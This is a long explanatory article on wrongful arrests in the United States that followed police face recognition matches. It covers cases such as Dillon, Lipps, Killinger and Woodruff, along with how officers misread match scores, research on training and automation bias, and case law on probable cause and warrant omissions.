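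The researchers also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants who picked someone rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 10 for the largest gallery, 5.4 for the middle one and 5.8 for the smallest. Only the difference between the largest and middle galleries was statistically significant, and the ratings include people who picked a filler. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since those who picked someone averaged 7.5 when the culprit was in the lineup.

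The American Psychology-Law Society has called for police to have "evidence-based suspicion" before putting someone in a lineup (Katzman, 2021). A face match arguably meets that standard, because a 31% chance of guilt is far more than a hunch. But the match and the lineup both measure how much the suspect resembles the culprit, and police then count that resemblance twice.

### How police turned a rejection into a pick

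In December 2020, two men beat Michael Feldman, a security guard, on a train platform near St. Louis. Feldman suffered a brain injury and told police he remembered almost nothing. Months later, a detective submitted a blurry still to face recognition software, though a hood and surgical mask hid part of one attacker's face. The software searched more than 250,000 local arrest photographs and returned several candidates, including Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the crime scene.

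The Washington Post reports, from body-camera footage and court records, that officers showed Feldman six photographs eight months after the attack. He narrowed them down to two, put Gatlin's on the discard pile, and pointed at the other man. The detectives did not immediately accept this, and Feldman brought Gatlin's photograph back, unsure which man it was. One of the detectives asked him to picture the two men wearing a stocking cap. Feldman then picked Gatlin, and the detective said "Okay!" and told him to circle the photograph and sign his name.

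Feldman told the police he thought it was the other man, whom they knew to be innocent. If his memory was at all reliable, that was the most useful thing he told them. But his final answer was the only evidence they had when they filed the complaint against Gatlin. The complaint stated that Gatlin "has been identified" but did not explain how.

Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024 a judge watched the video and barred prosecutors from using the identification. They dropped the charges the following month. The lead detective, who had been present at the lineup, admitted in court that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect. A spokeswoman for the St. Louis County police told the newspaper that the department trains officers to find independent evidence and that a supervisor must review such cases.

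### Officers who look at the same picture

Sometimes the only confirmation comes from an officer who compares the suspect's photograph with the still. Garvie (2023), a researcher who trains defence lawyers, likens picking a match from search results to picking someone from a lineup under conditions that invite bias. In one respect the officer is in a worse position than an eyewitness, because the officer has seen the culprit only in the image that the software used.

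The Washington Post found four cases in which police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested people without independent corroboration. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were still open when the newspaper published its investigation. The local prosecutor defended the arrests, arguing that officers must be allowed to use "common sense". Relying on common sense is reasonable when an officer knows the suspect well, but not when the suspect is a stranger.

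Someone who knows the suspect can still give a worthless confirmation if police pressure them. After software returned Alonzo Sawyer as a suspect in an assault on a Maryland bus driver, police pressured a probation officer into confirming that Sawyer was the attacker, according to the newspaper. Sawyer's wife confronted the probation officer, who apologised and withdrew the statement. Police would have learned more by showing the still to people who knew Sawyer without saying that he was the suspect.

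A single match can also look like several when police forces pass it on. Yu and Wessler describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman whom Maryland police suspected of bank fraud. They work for the ACLU, which represents her, so this is her side of the story. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the fraudster to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photograph.

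The investigator told police in one Maryland county that Williams's name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the fraudster as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation. Detectives then compared the photographs and thought they looked alike. The three police forces seemed to have separate grounds for suspecting her, but all three suspicions came from one anonymous search.

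Williams says she had never been to Maryland. Her social media posts from the time of the fraud were tagged with locations in Oklahoma, but Yu and Wessler write that no detective tried to find out where she had been. The police also did not investigate the name on a fraudulent cheque, which was not connected with the victims' accounts. Williams was arrested in June 2021 and spent six months in jail before the last charges were dropped.

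### Robert Dillon's 93% match

Dillon's case combines a bare score, a lineup and a warrant request that left out the evidence in his favour. Most of what follows consists of allegations from the complaint that the ACLU filed for him in July 2026 against the city of Jacksonville Beach, two officers and the Jacksonville sheriff.

On 2 November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance video on the restaurant's computer screen. The complaint alleges that these photos were later used for the face search, although they were blurred and showed the face partly in shadow and turned to one side. Police could have exported a sharper image from the video.

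The case went to another officer, Scott O'Connell, who sent the pictures to neighbouring agencies. According to O'Connell's notes, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied in December that software had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The ACLU believes the sergeant did not say how many other candidates there were, how they had scored, or that the result was only a lead. Without that information, O'Connell could not tell whether a score of 93% was remarkable or ordinary.

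O'Connell called Dillon the same day. Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. He also mentioned a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to Dillon, O'Connell answered that he was convinced it was Dillon.

In January 2024 another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. She had been too busy on the night to hear everything the man said to the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer. Having seen him several times made her a better witness in one way, but the police should also have doubted her choice, because Dillon lives 300 miles away and is unlikely to be a regular at that McDonald's. The police never showed any photographs to the girl.

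O'Connell also asked for number-plate data. Cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's two vehicles anywhere in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This did not prove his innocence, since he could have come in another car or missed the cameras. Suppose the cameras would have recorded a culprit's car half the time. In the invented example, the lineup raised the odds of guilt to 0.6 to 1. The lack of a camera record would cut them to 0.3 to 1, or a 23% chance of guilt, which is lower than before the lineup. A search covering the months when the regular customer had been visiting would have been even more informative.

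The file then contains no entries for six months. At the end of July 2024, O'Connell requested a warrant. His request cited the 93% match and described the man the manager had picked as "the same subject identified" by facial recognition. A judge would naturally read this as two separate pieces of evidence that agreed. The complaint alleges that O'Connell left out the phone call, the plate search, the distance to Dillon's home, the manager's remark about a regular customer, and the poor quality of the pictures.

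The judge signed the warrant the next day. A deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife on 26 August, and Dillon spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges two months later.

Jacksonville Beach police responded that they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office and that "It is solely their decision" whether to proceed. T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff, said that if an officer offered him a face match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". But one of his own sergeants had sent the "93% match". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs a face database for Florida police, said it was wrong to find probable cause based "solely" on a face search.

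But O'Connell also had the manager's identification, so he did not rely solely on the search. As in the Williams case, the rules did not specify whether a lineup was enough.

### Angela Lipps and the fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. Facial recognition led police to Angela Lipps, the Tennessee woman in Vagle's example of police avoiding accountability. US Marshals arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in July while she was looking after four young children.

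A woman whom facial recognition wrongly linked to a fraud spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). A lawyer there then asked for her bank records. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that the records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She left jail on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home, car and dog because she could not pay her bills from jail.

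According to Biometric Update, the officer in charge seems to have checked the match against Lipps's social media accounts and the photograph on her driving licence. That comparison can show that she looks like the woman in the picture, which was already likely once the software had returned her, but it can't show that she was in Fargo.

In September 2026 Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. The lawsuit alleges that Heck knew she lived in Tennessee, did not match the description of the woman on the surveillance video, and had no unexplained money. It also alleges that police in neighbouring West Fargo considered the match too weak to justify charges by itself, and that Heck did not disclose that the search used the photograph on the fake ID rather than an image from the video.

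If that last allegation is true, the match had another weakness that would not show up in any score. A fake ID may carry a photograph of someone other than the person using it, so the software could identify the face on the card correctly and still lead police to an innocent woman. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but Heck could have guarded against it by comparing Lipps with the woman in the video.

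Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, said "the system isn't perfect" and that prosecutors had found probable cause to file charges. The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face recognition software. The dismissal leaves prosecutors free to charge Lipps again if they find more evidence, and Zibolski said the investigation would continue.

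In both cases, the police responded by pointing to the prosecutors, whose approval adds little if it rests on the detective's account.

### Arrests without independent evidence

The Washington Post identified 75 American police departments that use facial recognition and asked for their records. Forty shared records of cases in which the software had led to an arrest, but 17 of those departments gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the remaining 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

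That is nearly two thirds of the departments with usable records, but the share of arrests that lacked independent evidence may be different. The newspaper counted a department whether it had made one such arrest or dozens, and it gave no total for the arrests. Some departments denied arresting people on the software's result alone but provided no documents, and others argued that their officers could judge for themselves whether two photographs showed the same person. Some of the people they arrested were presumably guilty.

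The sample was also small. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition software, has told potential investors that 3,100 American police departments use its products. Departments that keep and release detailed records may be more careful than the rest. Defendants often cannot supply the missing information, because authorities routinely failed to tell them that police had used the software, according to the newspaper team's own summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*.

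### Sixteen known wrongful arrests

The newspaper knew of eight people whom American police had wrongfully arrested after a face match. Yu and Wessler counted 14 by April 2026, and the ACLU counted 15 by July. The fifteenth was Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office held for nearly three months over a car theft. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) then added a supermarket manager whom Jacksonville deputies had falsely accused of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online, bringing the total to at least 16.

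McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames the Jacksonville arrests on police treating candidate matches as probable cause. Three of the 16 cases, including Dillon's, involve the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. Its practices may be unusually bad, or one case may have led journalists and lawyers to look for others.

The rising count does not prove that wrongful arrests are becoming more common, because many become public only years later. Police arrested both Gatlin and Kimberlee Williams in 2021, but their cases became public in 2025 and 2026.

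In more than half of the ACLU's 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup. These cases show that lineups can fail after a face match, but not how often, because when a witness rejects a lookalike, police may drop the suspect, and then there is no wrongful arrest to count.

### The checks that police skipped

The Washington Post concluded that basic police work could probably have cleared most of the eight people it knew of before their arrest. Its reporting and the ACLU's accounts show what police overlooked or did not try to find out:

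| Person arrested | What police could have checked |
|---|---|
| Robert Williams | He was driving home from work at the time of the theft |
| Nijeer Parks | DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man |
| Michael Oliver | He had full sleeves of tattoos, unlike the man in the picture |
| Porcha Woodruff | She was eight months pregnant, which the victim had not mentioned |
| Randal Quran Reid | He had never been to Louisiana, where the crime took place |
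| Alonzo Sawyer | He said he was at his sister-in-law's house |
| Jason Vernau | His bank records and the time on the video |
| Christopher Gatlin | Nothing else connected him with the crime |

Woodruff's lineup also shows how police can weaken an identification through their choice of photograph. According to Argueta and colleagues, the software had returned an old arrest photograph. Police had access to a recent driving licence picture but put an older one in the lineup, and the victim picked it. The lineup therefore tested whether the culprit resembled Woodruff as she had looked years earlier.

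The Washington Post reports that New Jersey police arrested Parks although the DNA and fingerprints clearly pointed to someone else, while Yu and Wessler write that police did not wait for the results. In both accounts, police had evidence that did not depend on anyone's face but acted on the match instead. The town settled Parks's lawsuit for $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

Vernau is missing from the ACLU's list, perhaps because the software identified him correctly. Miami police arrested him in July 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, and he spent three days in jail. A bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque at the same branch on the same day as the fraud. His lawyer said that police never looked at the time of the transaction.

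An alibi check would not have prevented Gatlin's arrest. He thinks he was at home with his family on the morning of the attack, but police first approached him eight months later, when he had no way to prove it. A rule that police must look for exculpatory evidence cannot protect someone who has none left. Gatlin would have stayed free only if police had needed independent evidence against him before arresting him.

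## How officers are trained to use scores

An officer who believes that a 93% match means a 93% chance of guilt may see little reason to check an alibi, even though checking one takes no knowledge of face recognition. Specialists who run searches, detectives who receive the results and patrol officers who act on an alert all need to understand that the score is not the chance of guilt, and their training differs a great deal.

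### Specialists

Specialists get the most training. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, a practitioner body that writes voluntary guidelines, divides face comparison into quick checks in the field, review of candidate lists, and formal examination for court, which demands the most skill. For careful comparisons, it recommends examining the two faces feature by feature, much as the Michigan examiner did in the Williams case. The FBI's course for its own staff lasts three days.

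Many law enforcement staff have run face recognition searches without training. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies in *Facial Recognition Services* (2023). All seven had started using outside face recognition services without requiring training. Between October 2019 and March 2022, the agencies that had data ran about 63,000 searches, roughly 60,000 of them while no training requirement was in force. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 people who had used one of these services had completed the training. FBI officials had told colleagues elsewhere in the bureau that certain staff had to take the training, but in practice the bureau only recommended it.

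An agency that doesn't know whether its staff are trained can't cite their training as a reason to trust the results. These figures don't measure how many searches went wrong, though, and some of the staff may have learned to compare faces elsewhere.

By April 2023, two of the seven agencies had begun to require training. That September, the Department of Homeland Security adopted a directive barring enforcement action based solely on a match. Since then, phone apps have brought the technology to immigration agents and, as Anderson reported, to some local police. A three-day course is feasible for a few hundred specialists but hard to provide for every officer with a phone.

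Even a good course in comparing faces leaves out much of what a score means. An examiner can learn to compare ears and scars without learning that a larger gallery produces more lookalikes, or that the culprit may not be in the gallery. The examiner also needs to know which faces are easy to confuse. In Grid's *Can police use facial recognition as probable cause?* (2022), Garvie explains that both software and humans tend to confuse people of the same race, sex and age. Practising only on pairs of obviously different people therefore doesn't prepare an examiner to catch the mistakes the software tends to make.

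### Detectives

Detectives often receive a warning about scores but no training in how to use them. This was the case in Detroit until the city settled with Williams and agreed to train its detectives.

A warning may have little effect on someone who doesn't understand the reason for it. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief by civil liberties groups and defence lawyers, says that a detective in an Ohio murder case had been warned that a match was only an investigative lead. It says he still relied on the match as an identification when he applied for a search warrant, and did not mention the software in his affidavit. Police in Florence, Kentucky, also had a policy that treated matches as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a man they arrested in 2024 alleges the detective did not follow it.

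One concern Peterson and colleagues list is that relying on the technology could gradually weaken officers' other investigative skills. If it did, detectives would become less able to corroborate a match just as matches became more common. Nobody seems to have measured this, but it is a reason to teach the software as part of ordinary detective work rather than as a separate computer course.

### Patrol officers and the arrest of Jason Killinger

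Patrol officers have the least time to think about an alert, and some have had no training at all. On 17 September 2023, the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, called the police about a trespasser. According to *Complaint* (Keyser-Cooper, 2026), the lawsuit's opening document, the casino said its face recognition software had positively identified the man as someone it had barred months earlier for sleeping there, whom the complaint calls M.E. He was actually Jason Killinger, a UPS long-haul driver on a break.

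Killinger says he showed the officer, Richard Jager, several identity documents, a UPS pay stub and his vehicle registration, all in his name. Jager arrested him anyway. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino* quotes Jager's reasoning from body-camera footage. Jager conceded that Killinger could have a "doppelgänger", but said the software showed "a 100% match". He thought a reasonable person would conclude that the pictures, including the one on Killinger's driving licence, all showed one man with "two different IDs with two different names". Killinger says he was even accused of getting a fake licence with help from a friend at the licensing office.

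Jager was counting one resemblance twice. Killinger looked like M.E., so any licence photograph of Killinger would too, and the photograph's resemblance to M.E. gave Jager no reason to think that the licence was fake.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the documents should have mattered. Suppose a casino compares 10,000 visitors a day with a list of 1,000 banned people, and the software wrongly matches one in every 10 million pairs of strangers. It would make 10 million comparisons a day and produce one false alert on average. If it also caught one banned person a day, half of its alerts would be right. Now suppose that half of innocent visitors could produce a licence, a pay stub and a vehicle registration in their own name, but only one banned visitor in 50 could produce such a set in a false name. An innocent visitor would then be 25 times as likely as a banned one to have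 these documents, so producing them would lower the chance that the alert was right from 50% to about 4%.

Jager could also have settled the matter easily by checking Killinger's identity, because Killinger was a trespasser only if he was M.E. Fingerprints eventually proved that he was not M.E. By then he had been in custody for about four hours, according to This Is Reno (2026), or half a day, according to Our Town Reno. He says the arrest left him with bruises and shoulder pain.

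### Who is responsible for an untrained officer

Killinger settled with the casino and in July 2025 sued Jager, at first without suing the city. Jager admitted in his deposition that he had received no training in facial recognition. He also testified that the department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The department had no policy on the technology. Jager has since apologised, attended a training session and said he would not make the same decision again.

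This testimony shifted attention to the city, and in late March 2026 Judge Miranda Du allowed Killinger to add Reno as a defendant. She found that Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest itself. Qualified immunity protects officials who have not violated clearly established rights, but it doesn't cover cities. Killinger is still pursuing Jager over other allegations, including excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabrication of evidence.

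The Supreme Court held in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) that a city is liable for an officer's violation of someone's rights only if the plaintiff shows that the city's own policy or custom caused it. In *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), the Court held that poor training can meet this test, but only if it amounts to "deliberate indifference" to the rights of the people police deal with. Under *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), plaintiffs ordinarily have to prove this indifference with a pattern of similar violations that should have alerted the city to the problem.

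Such a pattern is hard to prove for face recognition. Jager said that officers had relied on matches many times, but most of those matches may have been correct, and a city wouldn't learn from correct arrests that its training is inadequate. People who are released after a false match may never learn that software was involved. Killinger's lawyers can now look into how often Reno police based arrests on the technology. They could also argue that the need for training was obvious even without earlier mistakes. The Court left room for this argument in *Canton*, giving the example of a city that gives officers guns without teaching them when they may shoot.

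Killinger must also show that training would have made a difference. Jager's statement that he would now decide differently is useful but not conclusive evidence, because he knows how the case turned out and an officer accused of a wrongful arrest has a reason to blame his training.

Burt (2026) reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, took up Killinger's cause in September 2026. The city's liability was still in dispute in mid-October and depended on its police training, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026).

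A ruling against Reno would give other cities a financial reason to train their officers, but they might buy the cheapest course that satisfies a court. It therefore matters which kinds of training work.

### Courses in comparing faces

Short courses in comparing faces mostly don't improve accuracy. Towler and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested trainees on pairs of faces before and after courses that professionals use. Courses of between an hour and half a day did not make novices more accurate. Longer training for specialists brought modest gains, and only on some tests. Most trainees still believed they had improved. This could do harm in a police force, because an examiner who is more confident but no more accurate will be harder to persuade that a match is wrong.

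Some courses have also taught poor techniques. Towler, White and Kemp (2014) found that classifying faces by shape, such as oval or round, did not help people match them. A face's apparent shape can change with the camera or the angle.

Training based on what experts do has produced better results. In *Diagnostic feature training improves face matching accuracy* (2021), Towler and colleagues found that forensic examiners pay more attention than novices to ears and to marks such as scars and moles. A few minutes of training novices to do the same raised their accuracy by about six percentage points. This is encouraging for specialists with clear photographs, but the training would have helped less with the blurred picture of the Shinola thief.

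Feedback also helps. In *Feedback training for facial image comparison*, White and colleagues (2014) told participants whether they were right after each pair of faces. Participants' accuracy improved, and those who started out weakest also got better at matching new faces. Police examiners rarely get such feedback on the job.

However, a gain of this size adds little to the case against a suspect. In the earlier example, an examiner's approval raised the chance that a candidate was the culprit from 31% to 43%. If training improved both of the examiner's rates by six points, so that she approved 91% of correct matches and 44% of false ones, her approval would raise the chance to 48%, far below the 90% that a phone record gave. A department with a limited budget would probably gain more by teaching detectives to get phone records.

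### Practice with software that fails

Other training is meant to change how people respond to a machine's advice. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. A computer diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and participants could look up readings to check whether it was right. All of them had been told that the computer could make mistakes, but only some had seen it make any during training.

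Participants who had experienced the automated aid's failures checked its advice more thoroughly. But even they did not look up everything they needed to verify a diagnosis, and they were still at some risk of following a wrong one. The study had only 24 participants, too few to measure the benefit precisely. Checking was also much easier than in police work, since the readings were on the screen, while a detective may have to wait weeks for phone records.

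Explaining the danger can have some effect too. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues used a simulated flight task and told some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. These participants followed wrong advice less often, but they were no better at noticing problems the computer had failed to flag. This result is fairly hopeful for police, because they arrest the wrong person when they follow wrong advice. But the participants were students who had just been trained, while an officer may not encounter a false match until years after a course.

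A more recent trial suggests how much of the problem remains after longer training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive correct advice throughout and the other half to receive advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

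Doctors who received only correct advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 21. Both groups received correct advice on the other three cases. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

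The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the training may have reduced the damage from the chatbot's errors. But 20 hours of training, much more than most officers can expect, did not protect the doctors from those errors, even though they were experts in the subject. Police are worse off in one way, because an officer can't reliably recognise a wrong match from two photographs, whereas the doctors could recognise a wrong diagnosis from the symptoms. However, a chatbot gives reasons for its answer, which may persuade people in a way that a score alone does not.

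### What police should learn

Officers should learn what a score means, and a few examples may teach this better than a definition. An instructor could show them two matches with the same score, one from a list of ten employees and one from a gallery of a million licence photographs, and ask which is more likely to be right. Detectives should also learn to ask the specialist how many faces the software searched, how good the picture was, which other candidates it returned, and how often strangers score as high on pictures of that quality. An officer who had learned this might have asked the Peppermill what its "100%" meant. No study has tested whether such lessons prevent wrongful arrests, but they cost little.

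Practice on false matches has better support. A department could take solved cases, remove the culprit's photographs from a copy of the gallery, and run the searches again. Every face returned would then be wrong, and many would be lookalikes of the same race, sex and age. Trainees would judge a mix of these results and correct ones, and find out after each whether they were right. Too many false matches could make trainees reject good leads, so instructors should tell them that the mix differs from real searches. The exercise should also include the rest of the case file, because false matches are usually exposed by evidence such as an alibi.

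Detectives also need the habit of looking for evidence against the match. O'Brien (2009), in *Prime Suspect*, gave people a mock police file and asked some of them to name a suspect halfway through. Those who did read the rest of the file with more bias towards that person's guilt. Also asking them to explain why they might be wrong reduced the bias, but asking them to think of other suspects did not. The participants were not detectives and no one's liberty was at stake, but reading a case file with a suspect in mind is closer to a detective's work after a match than comparing two faces is.

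Before showing anyone a photograph, a detective could write down what evidence would prove the match wrong, and then look for it. For Killinger this would have been a fingerprint, and for Lipps a bank statement. Training can teach detectives to find such evidence, but it can't make them disclose it. The detective in the Dillon case allegedly failed to disclose such evidence.

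## What courts accept as grounds for arrest

Leaving out evidence that favours a suspect, as the detective in the Dillon case allegedly did, can make an arrest unlawful in the United States even if a judge has signed a warrant. The law is much less settled on whether police may arrest someone on a face match alone. Few judges have had to decide, partly because the question comes up only if the person arrested learns that police used facial recognition software.

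### How judges decide whether there is probable cause

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures and requires probable cause for a warrant. In the leading case on probable cause, *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), an anonymous letter accused a couple of dealing drugs. It predicted that the wife would drive to Florida and the husband would fly down to bring the car back full of drugs. Police saw the husband fly to Florida and then set off north by car. The Supreme Court held that a judge should decide whether the totality of the circumstances, meaning everything the police knew, established a "fair probability". It found the letter insufficient by itself but sufficient when combined with the journey.

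The Supreme Court has refused to define probable cause as a percentage. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men in it and arrested all three when none admitted owning it. The Court upheld the arrest of the front-seat passenger because an officer could reasonably infer that any or all of them were involved. In *Texas v. Brown* (1983), four justices wrote that probable cause does not require a belief to be more likely true than false.

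This low bar is the best legal argument for arresting on a score. If police may arrest on a belief that is more likely wrong than right, a match with a 97% chance of being correct should easily be enough. Even the earlier match with a 31% chance might be enough, since that is close to the one in three that some lawyers read into *Pringle*. Such scores are a strong example for scholars who would quantify probable cause.

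The argument works only if the detective knows that the match has a 97% chance of being correct, and a detective can't know that from a score alone. The totality of the circumstances also includes facts that count against the match. If an officer has a 97% match but also a record placing the suspect in another state at the time, the chance that the match is correct is below 97%.

### Misleading the judge who signs the warrant

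A judge usually knows only what the detective has written. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants*, studied electronic warrant requests in Utah and found that judges eventually approved 98% of them, with a median review time of three minutes. The approval rate may partly reflect good police work. But in three minutes a judge can't find out that a witness hesitated or that a picture was blurred unless the detective includes it in the request.

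In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the Supreme Court therefore allowed defendants to challenge the truth of a warrant request after the fact. The case was about false statements, and lower courts have since applied the same idea to omissions. In the federal Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, someone suing over an arrest must prove two things:

1. The officer made the false statement or omission deliberately, or with reckless disregard for the truth.
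2. It mattered to the finding of probable cause. To test this, the court removes the false statements, adds the missing facts, and asks whether the corrected request would still justify the arrest.

Dillon's lawsuit relies on the second step. The ACLU argues that if the warrant request had included the evidence in Dillon's favour, "no reasonable magistrate would have found probable cause". That seems plausible, since under the invented figures used earlier, the plate search alone halved the odds that he was the culprit.

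The first step is harder to prove, and it creates a bad incentive because the rule punishes officers who conceal evidence of innocence but does little about those who never look for it. Dillon's detective searched for Dillon's number plates, so he can be accused of hiding the result. He could have avoided that accusation by not searching.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

The clearest ruling against arrest on a face recognition match alone came on 6 November 2026, in a lawsuit that Alain Vizcay Osorio brought against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Police had arrested Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. According to the complaint, Kilmer relied on face recognition alone,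 although his department's policy did not allow a match to establish a suspect's identity. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy for police goes further, stating that a search result does not establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant.

Judge S. Chad Meredith refused Kilmer's request to dismiss the case, ID Tech reported, citing a Reuters story. He ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got his warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he came to suspect Osorio. At this stage, the judge also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials who have not violated a clearly established right.

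The breach of policy does not by itself make Osorio's arrest unconstitutional. The Supreme Court held in *Virginia v. Moore* (2008) that an arrest on probable cause does not violate the Fourth Amendment merely because state law forbade it, and a department's own policy has no greater force. The policy is still useful evidence that a Florence detective knew how much weight to give a match.

Much remains undecided, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would amount to a violation. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and may still show that he had other evidence. He can raise qualified immunity again after the evidence has been gathered, and officials can usually appeal a denial of immunity before trial.

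The ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration. Other Florence officers have arrested people after comparing the photographs themselves, and the local prosecutor defended this as common sense. If Kilmer did the same, he could argue that he identified Osorio and that the software only provided a lead. Face recognition software only flags two pictures as similar, and a detective then concludes that the person committed the crime. But if a court accepted the detective's own comparison as corroboration, the rule in *Osorio* would protect almost nobody, because a false match nearly always looks like the culprit.

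### Why Porcha Woodruff lost

Fifteen months earlier, Judge Judith Levy, in the same circuit, had ruled for the police in a case where the victim had also picked the suspect from a lineup. The suspect, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and spent ten hours in jail over a carjacking in Detroit, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). Levy set out the facts and her reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). A judge grants summary judgment, which decides a case without a trial, when no reasonable jury could find for the other side.

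On 29 January 2023, Laurence Walker gave a lift to a woman he did not know and spent some hours with her. After he dropped her off, she got into another vehicle, and a man got out of it and robbed Walker of his car at gunpoint. The next day, a woman returned Walker's stolen phone to a petrol station. The detective, LaShauntia Oliver, sent stills from the station's cameras for a face search, which returned 73 candidates. An investigator selected Woodruff from these, one colleague reviewed his choice, and another confirmed it. Levy found no evidence in the record of how he had chosen her.

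Walker then picked Woodruff from six photographs, explaining that he had spent several hours with the woman. Oliver requested a warrant the next day. She later testified that she did so because of Walker's choice and her look at Woodruff's criminal history.

Woodruff's lawyers argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have cleared her. Levy rejected this argument because a judge reviewing whether a warrant request contained enough evidence looks only at what is written in it, and because Woodruff had cited no applicable law requiring an officer to investigate further when the officer knows of no evidence of innocence.

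Her lawyers also listed three omissions:

| What the warrant request left out | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|
| The lineup photograph was eight years old | Another detective had prepared the lineup, and nothing showed that Oliver knew the photograph's age or that it mattered |
| Police records listed a tattoo on Woodruff's arm, but Oliver saw none in the video | The tattoo could have been small, faded, removed or out of sight, and leaving it out was at most negligent |
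| Woodruff was eight months pregnant | Oliver did not know |

The ruling on the tattoo is defensible, because Walker had described the woman as wearing a black jacket, which could have covered an upper arm. The pregnancy shows the law's weakness more clearly. It was the most important fact in the case, but it didn't count because nobody had gone to look.

Levy found plenty of evidence that the woman at the petrol station had helped with the robbery. She had pulled at Walker in his car, appeared to take something from him, and later joined the robber's vehicle. But none of this shows that the woman was Woodruff. Apart from a criminal record, which many people in a police database would have, only the face match and Walker's choice connected Woodruff with the crime.

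Police had a better way to check who the woman was. On the day the face search returned Woodruff's name, they arrested Daniel White in Walker's stolen car. When they showed him a picture of the woman, he called her Trinidad and said they were Facebook friends. He might have lied, but he apparently knew her. Police could have shown him Woodruff's photograph or looked through his list of friends. The opinion does not mention anyone doing either.

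### The argument the judge did not decide

In a brief challenging the warrant on different grounds, the ACLU (2024) argued that a match cannot serve as a positive identification, and that a lineup built on a match is inherently suggestive because the software has already chosen someone who looks like the culprit. If so, Walker's choice added little to the match, and the two together did not amount to probable cause.

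Earlier cases give this argument some support. In *Ahlers v. Schebil* (1999), the Sixth Circuit held that police may normally rely on an eyewitness to establish probable cause, unless they have an apparent reason to think the witness is lying or mistaken. A detective who knows that a face search identified the suspect arguably has such a reason. However, the victim in this case had spent hours with the woman, and someone with that much contact is ordinarily a good witness.

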